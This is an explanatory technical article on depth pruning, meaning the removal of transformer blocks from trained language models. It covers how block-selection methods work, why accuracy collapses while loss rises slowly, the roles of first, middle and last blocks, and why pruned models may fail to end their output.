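# Removing transformer blocks from a trained language model: loss of output quality, failure to stop, and recovery

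## What a transformer block does and how a model ends its output

Depth pruning means deleting whole transformer blocks from a trained language model. A language model predicts how a text continues, and most models in use are a sequence of a few dozen blocks that share a design and differ only in the numbers set by training. Every block's input and output vectors have the same fixed size, so an engineer can remove ten blocks from the middle, connect the blocks on either side of the gap, and still have a model that runs, with less memory and less time per word. The quality of its text then depends on which blocks were removed and how many. Some models can lose a large share of their blocks and still answer multiple-choice questions, and some pruned models give a correct answer but then keep writing. Both effects depend on what a block contributes to a prediction and what makes a model end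 its output.

### From text to probabilities

Models process text in tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. Byte-pair encoding, the common way to build the vocabulary of tokens, repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into a new symbol. *Large Language Models* (Baptista, Stuart and Tran, 2026) illustrates this with the string "abcababc". Merging "ab" into "d" gives "dcddc", and merging "dc" into "e" gives "ede", so three tokens replace eight letters. For English text, the procedure yields a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

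An embedding table turns each token into a vector, which in large models is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through the blocks. Each block has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, a small neural network that works on each token's vector separately. Each part adds its result to the vector instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream, and describes it as a channel that does no processing itself and through which all the blocks pass information to one another.

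After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which gives one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities, as *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) describes. If the vocabulary had only three tokens, logits of 2, 1 and 0 would become probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent.

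### What goes missing with a block

Write $x_0$ for the embedding of the current token and $f_l$ for what block $l$ computes. (Through attention, $f_l$ also depends on the earlier tokens, which the notation leaves out.) Each block adds its result to its input, so the final vector after $L$ blocks is a sum:

$$x_L = x_0 + f_1(x_0) + f_2(x_1) + \dots + f_L(x_{L-1})$$

*The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, 2024) starts from this sum to explain why depth pruning might work. Deleting block $l$ removes its term $f_l(x_{l-1})$. This would hardly matter if the terms were many and independent, but each term depends on the ones before it. Block $l+1$ now receives $x_{l-1}$ instead of $x_l$, so its output changes, and so does the input to every later block.

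A toy example separates the two effects. The vector is a single number that starts at 4, and each of three blocks adds half of what it receives. The blocks add 2, 3 and 4.5, so the stream goes from 4 to 6 to 9 to 13.5. Without the middle block, it goes from 4 to 6 to 9. Subtracting only the middle block's 3 from 13.5 would give 10.5. The actual result is 1.5 lower because the third block receives 6 instead of 9 and so adds 3 instead of 4.5.

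Deleting a block therefore does little harm when the block barely changed its input, since the next block receives nearly what it received before. Gromov and colleagues also expected deleting an early block to do more damage than deleting a late one, because more blocks come after it. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* that removing the first block was catastrophic in every model they tried, while removing a single middle block did much less harm.

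Many current models divide the final vector by its root mean square, a measure of its size, before the unembedding. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses this to split the gap between two tokens' logits exactly, by adding up what the embedding and each part of each block contribute to the gap and dividing the sum by the root mean square. The same arithmetic must hold for the gap between the token that ends an output and the most probable alternative. Deleting a block removes its contribution, alters the later ones and changes the divisor. Because the divisor is positive, changing it cannot change which token is most probable, but it can make that token more or less probable.

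### How an output ends

One pass through the blocks gives probabilities for one next token. To write a whole answer, software repeatedly runs the model on the text so far, picks a token and appends it. According to Hugging Face's *Generation with LLMs*, a guide to the company's Transformers software library, this loop ends when the model produces the end-of-sequence token, a special entry in the vocabulary, or when the output reaches a maximum length, the token cap. The basic loop does not check whether the answer is complete.

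In the guide, Mistral-7B, a model without chat training, continues the text "A sequence of numbers: 1, 2" twice, and both times the output stops because it reaches a cap on new tokens. It ends at 5 with a low cap, and with a cap of 50 it runs to 16 and breaks off after a comma.

*A Non-monotonic Self-terminating Language Model* (2022) defines a non-terminating sequence as one in which the end-of-sequence token never appears, however long the sequence gets. Experiments cannot run forever, so researchers count the outputs that reach the token cap. If the cap is low, the count will include some long answers that would have ended.

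Whether a model stops also depends on how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, whereas sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax. Low temperatures concentrate the probability on the most probable token, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. If the end token has a probability of 1 per cent at every step and some other token always has a higher probability, greedy decoding will never stop. Sampling has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of running for 500 steps without stopping, though it may well stop in the middle of a sentence.

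Greedy decoding is also prone to loops. In Hugging Face's example, Mistral-7B continues "I am a cat." by repeating that sentence until it reaches the cap, but with sampling it moves on to new text. Because this looping occurs in a model with all its blocks, a count of runaway outputs from a pruned model means little without the same count for the original model under the same settings.

### Where the end token comes from

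Models learn the end-of-sequence token from data, like any other token. In pre-training, the first and longest stage, a model learns to predict each next token in a large collection of documents, and those who prepare the data mark where each document ends. The training data for *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) is one continuous stream with an end-of-text token after every document. *Screening Is Enough* (2026) describes a variant that uses the token only as a target. For example, the documents (a, b, c, d) and (e, f, g, h, i) give the input a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h and the targets b, c, d, END, f, g, h, i. Both schemes give the model one example of ending per document, and every other target is an example of continuing.

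Pre-training teaches a model where documents end, but the model learns where to end a reply during chat training. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows how a conversation becomes a single token sequence, in which markers name the speaker and, in its examples, an end token closes each of the model's replies. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a format for Meta's models in which termination tokens indicate when the turn passes between human and AI. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, so they also have an end-of-thinking token to close the working.

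An unpruned model can also fail to stop correctly. Trainers often fill up short examples with padding tokens and leave the padding out of the loss, the error that training reduces. *Supervised In-Context Fine-Tuning for Generative Sequence Labeling* (2025) warns that if the end token doubles as padding, the model never learns when to stop. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) reports that the base and chat versions of Qwen, Alibaba's model family, use different end markers, and that mixing the two yields answers that never end or that break off halfway through a function. Even with a correctly trained model, the software has to check for the right tokens. *Dropping the Anchor* (2026), for example, halts a Llama 3.1 chat model at any of three tokens, which mark the end of a text, a message or a turn. Anyone who attributes endless output to pruning has to rule out these errors first.

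### Perplexity, and what it misses

The most common measure of damage is perplexity. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models* defines it as the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the true next token. Suppose a model gives the true tokens in a three-token text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08. Their average is 1.39, and the exponential of that is 4, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among four tokens. If pruning lowers only the third probability, to 0.001, perplexity rises to 20.

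Perplexities are comparable only when they are measured with the same tokenizer and procedure. Hugging Face tested one version of OpenAI's GPT-2 on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia text. The model's perplexity was 19.44 when the text was cut into separate windows and 16.44 when the windows overlapped by half.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts each token of an existing text. At each position, the model receives the true preceding tokens, regardless of what it would have predicted. This is called teacher forcing, and models are usually trained this way too, as *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) notes. In free generation, the model receives its own previous output instead, so an early mistake becomes part of the text it must continue. A pruned model may therefore have tolerable perplexity but still generate poor text after a few sentences.

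A model's ability to stop barely affects its perplexity. If a document of 1,000 tokens ends with the end token, and the probability of that token falls from 0.9 to 0.001 while everything else stays the same, perplexity rises by 0.7 per cent. Hugging Face's recipe for WikiText-2 joins the passages with blank lines and puts no end token between them, so the same fall would not change the perplexity measured there.

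Benchmarks divide similarly into recognition tasks and generation tasks. In a recognition task, the tester supplies the possible answers and compares the probabilities that the model gives them, so the model never has to write or finish a sentence. MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, has four options per question, so guessing scores 25 per cent. BoolQ asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. A generation task, such as the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, requires the model to write out a solution token by token. But a scoring script that takes the first answer it finds can give full marks to an output that never ends.

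### Three ways to prune, and why depth is fast

Width pruning keeps every block but makes each one narrower, by removing neurons or attention heads (the parallel units of the attention part). Weight pruning sets individual weights to zero and leaves every matrix in its old shape. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Shortened LLaMA*, compared depth and width pruning on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, cutting it from 6.7 to 4.5 billion parameters in each case. They timed the output of 128 tokens on an Nvidia H100 processor, for one request at a time:

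| Version of LLaMA-7B | Blocks | Heads per block | Feed-forward width | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 32 | 11,008 | 2.4 s |
| Width-pruned (LLM-Pruner method) | 32 | 18 | 6,054 | 2.9 s |
| Depth-pruned | 21 | 32 | 11,008 | 1.6 s |

The width-pruned model is a third smaller than the original but slower. When a model writes one token at a time, fetching weights from memory takes longer than the arithmetic, and Kim and colleagues argue that shrinking the matrices helps little unless whole operations are removed, as they are when a block is deleted. Shrinking the matrices can also leave them with sizes that the processor handles inefficiently.

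Later measurements also show that depth pruning speeds up generation, and they show more benefit from width pruning than earlier ones did. *Forward-Free LLM Depth Pruning via Weight Redundancy* (2026) reports that removing 25 per cent of a model's depth cut the time per generated token by 23 to 25 per cent, without any special software. In *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (2026), removing 37.5 per cent of the depth made a model 1.56 times as fast, close to the proportional gain of 1.6. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a benchmark of real speed-ups, found gains from width pruning, but three varieties of it at 50 per cent sparsity only matched the generation speed of depth pruning at 34 to 45 per cent. Weight pruning gives little speed-up on ordinary hardware, which takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number.

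Much of the published evidence on failure to stop comes from width and weight pruning. Those methods change the terms of the residual sum but do not remove any block's term, so their results may not apply to depth pruning.

### Training after the cut

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less text than the original training used. Updating every weight takes a lot of memory. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, freezes the original weights and learns a correction to selected matrices, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a full update changes 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 LoRA correction has 65,536. QLoRA also stores the frozen weights at 4-bit precision, which let Gromov and colleagues run each of their experiments, on models of up to 70 billion parameters, on a single processor with 40 gigabytes of memory.

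When many blocks are removed, LoRA can recover less quality than updating all the weights. Kim and colleagues removed 45 per cent of the parameters of Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on LLaMA, by deleting blocks. LoRA brought its perplexity on WikiText-2 to 37.0. Updating all the weights on a large pre-training corpus brought it to 16.0, below the unpruned model's 17.1. Yet average accuracy on seven commonsense reasoning tests reached only 57.1 per cent, against 65.9 for the original.

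## Removing up to half the blocks of Llama-2-70B

Researchers were removing transformer blocks several years before depth pruning became a common way to shrink large language models. In *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019) used a method called LayerDrop, which skips each block with a probability of 20 per cent at every training step so that the model learns to work with blocks missing. They trained a 16-block model this way on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and then removed every other block. The remaining eight-block model had a perplexity of 20.78, and further training lowered it only to 20.56. Models trained without LayerDrop performed badly when blocks were removed. Even with LayerDrop, removing consecutive blocks did more harm than removing alternate ones.

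Sajjad, Dalvi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Effect of Dropping Layers of Pre-trained Transformer Models*, found that ordinary models could also work with blocks removed, provided that some training followed. They worked with BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, three 12-block models with roughly 110 million parameters each, and fine-tuned the shortened models separately on each task in GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. Removing the six blocks nearest the output lowered the average score by 2.9 points for BERT, 1.8 for XLNet and 0.9 for RoBERTa. Average scores declined gradually as they removed more blocks from the output end. Removing blocks from the input end was the worst of the strategies they tried. They also tested a rule that deletes blocks whose input and output vectors point in nearly the same direction. It worked well on XLNet, where it chose late blocks, and poorly on BERT, where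 it chose some early ones.

Gromov and colleagues (posted in 2024, published at the ICLR conference in 2025) applied a similar rule to much larger models that generate text. They could remove up to roughly half of the 80 blocks in Meta's Llama-2-70B before its scores on question-answering tests collapsed.

### Choosing which blocks to remove

The method removes one run of consecutive blocks, so only one of the remaining blocks sits directly after a gap. Removing the same number of scattered blocks would leave several gaps.

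The user chooses how many blocks to remove, $n$, and passes sample texts through the full model, recording the vector that enters each block. For every run of $n$ consecutive blocks, the method compares the vector that enters the run with the vector that leaves it. It deletes the run that changes the vector least and connects the blocks on either side. The user can then train the model briefly, a step Gromov and colleagues call healing.

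The measure of change is the angular distance. The vector $x_{l-1}$ enters block $l$, and $x_{l+n-1}$ enters block $l+n$, the first block after the run. The distance between them is

$$d = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{x_{l-1}\cdot x_{l+n-1}}{\lVert x_{l-1}\rVert\,\lVert x_{l+n-1}\rVert}\right)$$

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, and dividing the angle by $\pi$ puts the distance on a scale from 0 to 1. The distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way, 0.5 for vectors at right angles, and 1 for opposite vectors. For the vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4), the dot product is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. The angle is about 16 degrees and the distance is about 0.09. Gromov and colleagues compute the distance only at the last token of each text, because only that token's vector depends on the whole text. They add up the results over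 many texts. Block Influence, a related score for single blocks, uses the cosine directly.

Suppose a six-block model has vectors with only two components, so that a single angle gives each one's direction. The embedding points at 0 degrees, and the vectors after the six blocks point at 40, 65, 80, 86, 90 and 130 degrees. To remove two blocks, the method compares five runs:

| Blocks in the run | Direction entering | Direction leaving | Angular distance |
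|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0° | 65° | 0.36 |
| 2 and 3 | 40° | 80° | 0.22 |
| 3 and 4 | 65° | 86° | 0.12 |
| 4 and 5 | 80° | 90° | 0.06 |
| 5 and 6 | 86° | 130° | 0.24 |

Blocks 4 and 5 go, and block 6 now receives a vector at 80 degrees instead of 90.

The invented numbers follow the pattern that Gromov and colleagues found in real models. Late blocks generally turned the vector less than early ones did, but the last block turned it a lot. The method therefore tended to choose a run deep in the model that ended before the last block. Alibaba's Qwen models were an exception because some early runs also turned the vector very little. On Llama-2-7B, choosing blocks by angular distance gave clearly better MMLU scores than deleting them at random or from the input end.

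### Cutting from the deep end

If late blocks change the vector least, a user might skip the measurement and delete them. Gromov and colleagues tested this simpler rule, which keeps the last block and removes the $n$ blocks before it. To remove 32 of the 80 blocks in Llama-2-70B, the rule deletes blocks 48 to 79 and connects block 47 to block 80. This doesn't require loading the full model onto a graphics processor, which helps when the model is too big for the available hardware.

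With the simpler rule and no further training, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ dropped quickly towards chance, and the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rose steeply after even small cuts. With healing, the two methods gave nearly the same results. Choosing blocks by angular distance kept slightly more accuracy before the collapse, while the simpler rule perhaps delayed the collapse a little.

Healing took 5,000 steps of QLoRA training on C4, a large collection of web text. Models of up to 7 billion parameters were trained on 164 million tokens and larger ones on 328 million. QLoRA's corrections applied only to the feed-forward parts of the blocks, and for Llama-2-70B they had a rank of just 8. Gromov and colleagues concluded that this training repairs the mismatch at the gap and does not teach the model new knowledge. The results of the simpler rule support this conclusion, since a small correction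 trained on ordinary web text is unlikely to have taught the model the facts that MMLU tests.

### Accuracy collapses while the loss rises slowly

As Gromov and colleagues removed more blocks, MMLU accuracy stayed almost flat and then fell abruptly to about 25 per cent, the score for guessing. The point of collapse differed widely between model families:

| Models | Blocks in the full model | Share removed when MMLU accuracy falls to chance |
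|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B, 13B and 70B | 32, 40 and 80 | about 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | about 35% |
| Phi-2 (2.7B) | 32 | about 25% |
| Qwen 7B and 14B | 32 and 40 | about 20% |

For Llama-2-70B, the reported fall comes when between 40 and 50 per cent of the blocks, or 32 to 40, are removed. BoolQ scores followed the same pattern, collapsing at 20 to 55 per cent depending on the model, though healing made more difference to them than to MMLU scores. The order and number of examples in the prompt and the random seed of the healing run had little effect on the MMLU curve of Llama-2-13B.

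After healing, the loss on C4 rose slowly and continuously as more blocks were removed, even at the point where accuracy collapsed. This held until at least 80 per cent of the blocks were gone, which in Llama-2-70B is 64 of the 80 blocks. A slow rise in the loss can still mean a large drop in quality, because every increase of 0.69 doubles the perplexity.

### How one model can produce both curves

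Part of the explanation is that the loss changes whenever the correct option's probability changes, while accuracy changes only when a different option becomes the most likely. Suppose a question has two options and the correct option's logit is 2 higher than the other's. If pruning reduces this lead to 1, then 0.5, then −0.5, the correct option's probability falls from 88 to 73, 62 and 38 per cent. The loss on that answer rises from 0.13 to 0.31, 0.47 and 0.97, but accuracy stays at 100 per cent until the last step, when it drops to zero.

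This cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy falls suddenly to chance, which means that most questions fail at nearly the same depth. If the lead were large for some questions and small for others, the model would fail them one by one and average accuracy would decline gradually.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions*, found such a common point. They applied the final normalisation and unembedding matrix to the vector after each block, to see which answer the model would give if it stopped there. In the early blocks of Llama3-8B, one option dominated regardless of the question. The predictions then spread over the options, and at about block 18 of 32 the correct one became the most probable on average. This change came at block 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B and block 30 of 36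 in Qwen3-4B.

Removing blocks after this transition did little harm, but once the cuts reached earlier blocks, the correct option never moved ahead of the others. The model then chose the same option for most questions. On a four-option test with evenly distributed correct answers, always choosing the same option scores 25 per cent, so such a model performs at chance.

The depth of the transition is also consistent with the differences between families. When a model's answer is settled at block 18 or 19 of 32, about 40 per cent of its depth remains, compared with only 17 per cent in Qwen3-4B. Across models and tests, Shi and colleagues found a correlation of −0.96 between the depth of the transition and the share of blocks a model could lose before collapse. But they studied only three models, and two of them make the transition at almost the same depth, so the correlation depends heavily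 on Qwen3-4B.

Most of the loss on web text probably does not depend on this late choice between options. A model that can no longer pick the right letter in an exam can still predict common phrases, grammar and names that have already appeared in the text. Healing is also likely to help the loss more than exam accuracy, because Gromov and colleagues trained on one part of C4 and measured the loss on another, and did not train on exam questions. In Mistral-7B, healing with a lower LoRA rank improved MMLU accuracy but worsened the loss on C4. Gromov and colleagues suspect that the higher ranks overfitted to C4. They also used MMLU accuracy to choose the rank for several models, so the healed MMLU scores may be slightly inflated.

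Gromov and colleagues left open why healing removes the sudden jump from the loss but not from the accuracy. The results of Shi and colleagues suggest that too few blocks remain for the model to select an answer. Fine-tuning pruned versions of Llama3-8B partly restored the correct option's lead with 37.5 per cent of the blocks removed, but not with 40.6 per cent or more removed. This limit may be specific to their short training runs, and later recovery methods train for longer or on different data.

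Gromov and colleagues point to the small size of the earlier models to explain why Sajjad and colleagues saw no collapse. The kind of training may also explain it. Sajjad and colleagues trained each pruned model on the task they then tested, with up to 393,000 examples, and a shallow model can learn some of these tasks during such training. In *Why Lift so Heavy?*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2024) kept only the first of the 48 blocks of GPT2-XL, an early OpenAI model, and fine-tuned it to sort short texts by topic, emotion, sentiment or type of question. Its average accuracy was 79.5 per cent, against 77.0 for the full model after the same training, so these tests could hardly reveal the loss of the other 47 blocks.

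### Are deep blocks idle, or is knowledge stored early?

Gromov and colleagues wrote that their results could mean that training makes poor use of the deep blocks, or that the shallow blocks play a critical part in storing knowledge. These could both be true, since a deep block that does almost nothing would not store much knowledge.

Later work supports the first reading. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) measured how skipping one block changes what the later blocks compute, and found that blocks in the second half depend very little on one another. It also trained linear maps between the blocks of a shallow model and those of a deeper one. Blocks at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the deeper model spreads similar computation over more blocks instead of adding further steps. But nearly all blocks still mattered for predicting the current token.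 *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) also found that Qwen-2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters underuse their depth, across different kinds of training and levels of task difficulty, though it warns that some of its measures are unstable.

One proposed cause is the normalisation that most current models apply to the input of each block. According to the "curse of depth" argument, summarised in *Void in Language Models* (2025), this design keeps training stable but lets the variance of the residual stream grow with depth, until deep blocks pass on their input almost unchanged. The longer the stream vector, the less an addition of fixed size turns it. Adding a vector of length 1 at right angles turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees, an angular distance of 0.25, but turns a stream of length 10 by less than 6 degrees, a distance of 0.03.

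The evidence on where knowledge is stored is weaker. If accuracy holds after a block is removed, the model did not need that block to answer the questions, but the block may have held a second copy of the same facts. A collapse in accuracy also does not show that the last block removed contained the knowledge. Shi and colleagues removed half the blocks of Llama3-8B, which destroyed its accuracy on school science questions. The pruned model's output vectors, averaged over the tokens, still most resembled those after block 24 of the original. At the token where the model had to choose an answer, they most resembled those after block 9. Shi and colleagues infer that the pruned model kept much of its knowledge but could no longer use it to choose an answer. Similar vectors are only indirect evidence of knowledge, but the result undermines the inference that a model has lost facts when its accuracy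 falls.

Removing deep blocks raises the loss, so Gromov and colleagues also asked what those blocks do. On GSM8K and on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of common sense, Llama-2-70B's scores fell with any amount of pruning. On a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, accuracy stayed flat at first, as it had on ordinary MMLU. They concluded that deep blocks matter more for reasoning than for recalling facts, and that having to write many tokens had not caused the damage. However, the full model scored only about 43 per cent on the written version, against 69 on the ordinary one, so it had less accuracy to lose.

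Song, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning*, cast doubt on the division between facts and reasoning. They removed blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, without healing, and found that how important a block appears can depend on how the test is scored. When they scored MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, only the earliest blocks seemed to matter. When the models had to write their answers to the same questions, removing middle and deep blocks also lowered scores substantially. On HellaSwag, which Gromov and colleagues had used as a test of reasoning, removing middle and deep blocks from LLaMA-3.1-8B hardly affected its score. Gromov and colleagues healed their models after pruning, which may explain some of the disagreement over written answers.

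The high scores of the pruned Llama-2-70B on MMLU and BoolQ thus show that it could still recognise a correct answer among the options. They do not show whether it could produce that answer without the options, write several coherent sentences or end its output. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) pruned individual weights rather than blocks, setting half of Qwen3-8B's weights to zero. They tested the pruned model on questions that the full model had answered correctly both by choosing an option and by writing the answer. On about 28 per cent of these questions, the pruned model still chose the right option but no longer wrote the right answer.

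## Deleting one block at a time

Researchers can delete one block, test the model, and restore the block before moving on to the next. This tells them more about which blocks affect the model's scores than deleting half the blocks at once. Lad and colleagues did this for four GPT-2 models and four models from EleutherAI's Pythia family, ranging from 12 to 48 blocks. They ran every altered model on a million tokens of the Pile, a large text collection, without further training. They also swapped neighbouring blocks, so that both still ran but in the wrong order.

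### Measuring the change in a prediction

Their main measure was the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the altered model's probabilities with those of the intact one. If the intact model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the altered model gives it $Q(t)$, the usual form is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. Suppose the intact model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If deleting a block changes these to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the divergence is 0.09. If it changes them to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.63, and a different token is now the most likely.

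KL divergence measures how much a deletion changes the model's prediction. Unlike perplexity, it does not depend on the true next token, so a deletion that improves the prediction also raises it. Lad and colleagues therefore also recorded how often the most probable token stayed the same, and the entropy of the prediction, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens.

Deletions and swaps generally preserved 72 to 95 per cent of the intact model's top predictions, with the first block as the clearest exception. Swapping two middle blocks did less harm than deleting one. Models with more blocks were more robust. GPT-2 was more robust than Pythia, possibly because OpenAI trained it with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or because each GPT-2 block holds a smaller share of the model's parameters. The experiments do not separate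 these causes.

### First, middle and last blocks

Without its first block, a model gave very high-entropy predictions, spreading probability over many tokens rather than settling on one wrong token. Lad and colleagues infer that the first block works as an extension of the embedding table. This is easy to see in Pythia, where the attention and feed-forward parts of each block run in parallel on the same input. The first block's feed-forward part therefore receives only the current token's embedding, and its output depends only on that token. Without that output, every later block receives vectors unlike those it received in training.

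Newer models show the same weakness. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested two Qwen3.5 models and IBM's Granite4.0-1B on looking up a value from earlier in the prompt. All three combine ordinary attention with substitutes that need less computation. Deleting only the first block left their accuracy at between 0 and 5 per cent.

The last block is also sensitive, but less consistently. Swapping the last two blocks severely degraded the predictions of Pythia models but left most of GPT-2 models' predictions unchanged.

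Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Layers as Painters*, found a similar division in Llama2-7B. They skipped or swapped blocks and measured how well the model predicted the last word of a passage. Skipping an early block severely damaged its predictions, but changes to most of the other blocks did little harm, except in the last few. They also compared the residual stream vectors after each block. In the 40-block Llama2-13B, the vectors fell into about four or five groups: those after the first block, those after the next three, a large middle group, and those after the last block or two. Vectors within the middle group pointed in similar directions, which helps explain why a middle block can work with input from an earlier block than usual.

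Blocks with similar vectors can still do different work. When Sun and colleagues replaced a run of middle blocks with copies of the central one, scores fell to the level of guessing faster than when they skipped the run. The longer version of the study, *Transformer Layers as Painters* (2024), traces this to the repeated additions, which push the vectors out of the range that later blocks can use. Running the middle blocks in reverse or random order did less harm than skipping them, so the blocks were still useful out of order.

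Overwriting a single block with its neighbour's weights can be harmless. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, tested this on the 24-block GPT-2 Medium, one block at a time. The KL divergence stayed below 0.10 for 22 of the 23 neighbouring pairs but was 2.60 for the first two blocks.

Perplexity results for Llama-2-7B are similar. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that, for 21 of the 31 blocks tested, removing the block on its own raised perplexity by less than 0.5. Removing block 12 raised it the least, by 0.22.

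### Four proposed stages of processing

Lad and colleagues proposed that models process text in four stages:

| Stage | Position | Proposed work |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First blocks | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names |
| Feature engineering | Up to about the middle | Work out what the text means in context |
| Prediction ensembling | From about the middle | Turn those meanings into candidates for the next token |
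| Residual sharpening | Last few blocks | Remove leftover information and adjust the final probabilities |

The evidence for detokenization comes partly from attention. Attention heads in early blocks put more of their weight on the previous five tokens than heads in later blocks do. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, one early head carried information from the first tokens of a four-token word to its last token, but did not show this pattern when the last four tokens of the text did not form a word.

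To study feature engineering, Lad and colleagues applied the unembedding matrix after every block, as Shi and colleagues later did to find where a model's answer settles. The resulting predictions came hardly any closer to the final prediction through the first half of the model. But the vectors were gaining information, since a simple classifier that used them to identify a word's meaning in context became more accurate up to around the middle blocks and then less accurate.

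The intermediate predictions began to approach the final one after about the midpoint of the network. Lad and colleagues suggest that many components contribute to this, which would explain why the model can lose one. If five blocks each add 0.5 to the right token's lead, deleting one reduces the lead from 2.5 to 2.0, and the model still predicts that token. They attribute this redundancy to the residual stream, which lets training build many short paths through the network instead of a single long one. Their experiments are consistent with that explanation but do not test it directly.

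The stages overlap, and more than one can occur in the same block. The curves average over many tokens, so some kinds of token may follow a different pattern.

### Neurons that raise or lower a token's probability

The evidence for the last two stages comes largely from individual neurons. Each neuron in a feed-forward part has a fixed output vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix shows how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each token.

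A prediction neuron strongly raises the logits of a small set of tokens, such as those ending in "-ing", and has little effect on the rest, while a suppression neuron strongly lowers the logits of a small set. Lad and colleagues found both kinds by examining how a neuron's effects are distributed over the vocabulary. In both cases, a few extreme values give the distribution high kurtosis (heavy tails). The distribution has positive skew for prediction neurons and negative skew for suppression neurons.

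Across 11 models, prediction neurons appeared around the middle of the network, became most common at about 85 per cent of the depth and then declined. Suppression neurons outnumbered them in the final blocks. The density varied greatly between model families. In some blocks of Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15 per cent of the neurons were prediction neurons and 25 per cent were suppression neurons, at least five times the density in GPT-2.

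Suppression can make a model more or less confident. For example, if a model is choosing among three tokens with logits of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 67, 24 and 9 per cent. Lowering the second logit by 1 raises the top token's probability to 79 per cent, while lowering the first logit by 1 instead ties the first two tokens at 42 per cent. Lad and colleagues found signs of both effects. In some Pythia models, entropy rose again in the final blocks, which suggests that those blocks were reducing overconfidence.

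To test whether neurons work together, researchers trained classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would be "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than any that used one, and sometimes better than the model's own top prediction. This is weak evidence for an ensemble, since a classifier with more inputs would usually do better anyway. Stronger evidence is that prediction neurons become more common as the model approaches its final prediction, but this is still a correlation.

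### Mathematics and code depend on particular blocks

Longer tasks give a different result from the experiments on ordinary text, which suggest that almost any middle block is dispensable. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) deleted each block in turn from the chat versions of Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They mostly left out the first block because deleting it gave such poor results. They tested each altered model on solving GSM8K problems, writing Python functions for the HumanEval+ benchmark and summarising news articles from the XSUM collection.

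Deleting even one block could lower scores substantially, though a few deletions did little damage, such as those of some early blocks in Qwen and some deep blocks in Llama. Deleting certain blocks sharply lowered the scores for mathematics or code, and the positions of these blocks differed between models and between the two tasks. Summaries got worse only where a deletion damaged the model's writing in general. One likely reason is that a summary can still be good with a badly chosen word, whereas one wrong number or missing bracket can ruin a solution or a program.

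In an earlier study from the same group, *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and on MATH500, a set of harder problems. They set all the weights of one block at a time to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the block. Accuracy fell most sharply when they removed block 23 of Qwen's 28 and blocks 15 and 18 of Llama's 32 (numbered from zero). Removing these critical blocks cut accuracy by 60 to 80 per cent.

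Nepal and colleagues found the same critical blocks in versions of each model with different later training: chat training, training on a stronger model's solutions, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This suggests that pre-training had already fixed their positions. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, no single deletion stood out, and the largest drops were only 10 to 30 per cent. However, the scoring was lenient, because an output passed if the right answer appeared anywhere in it.

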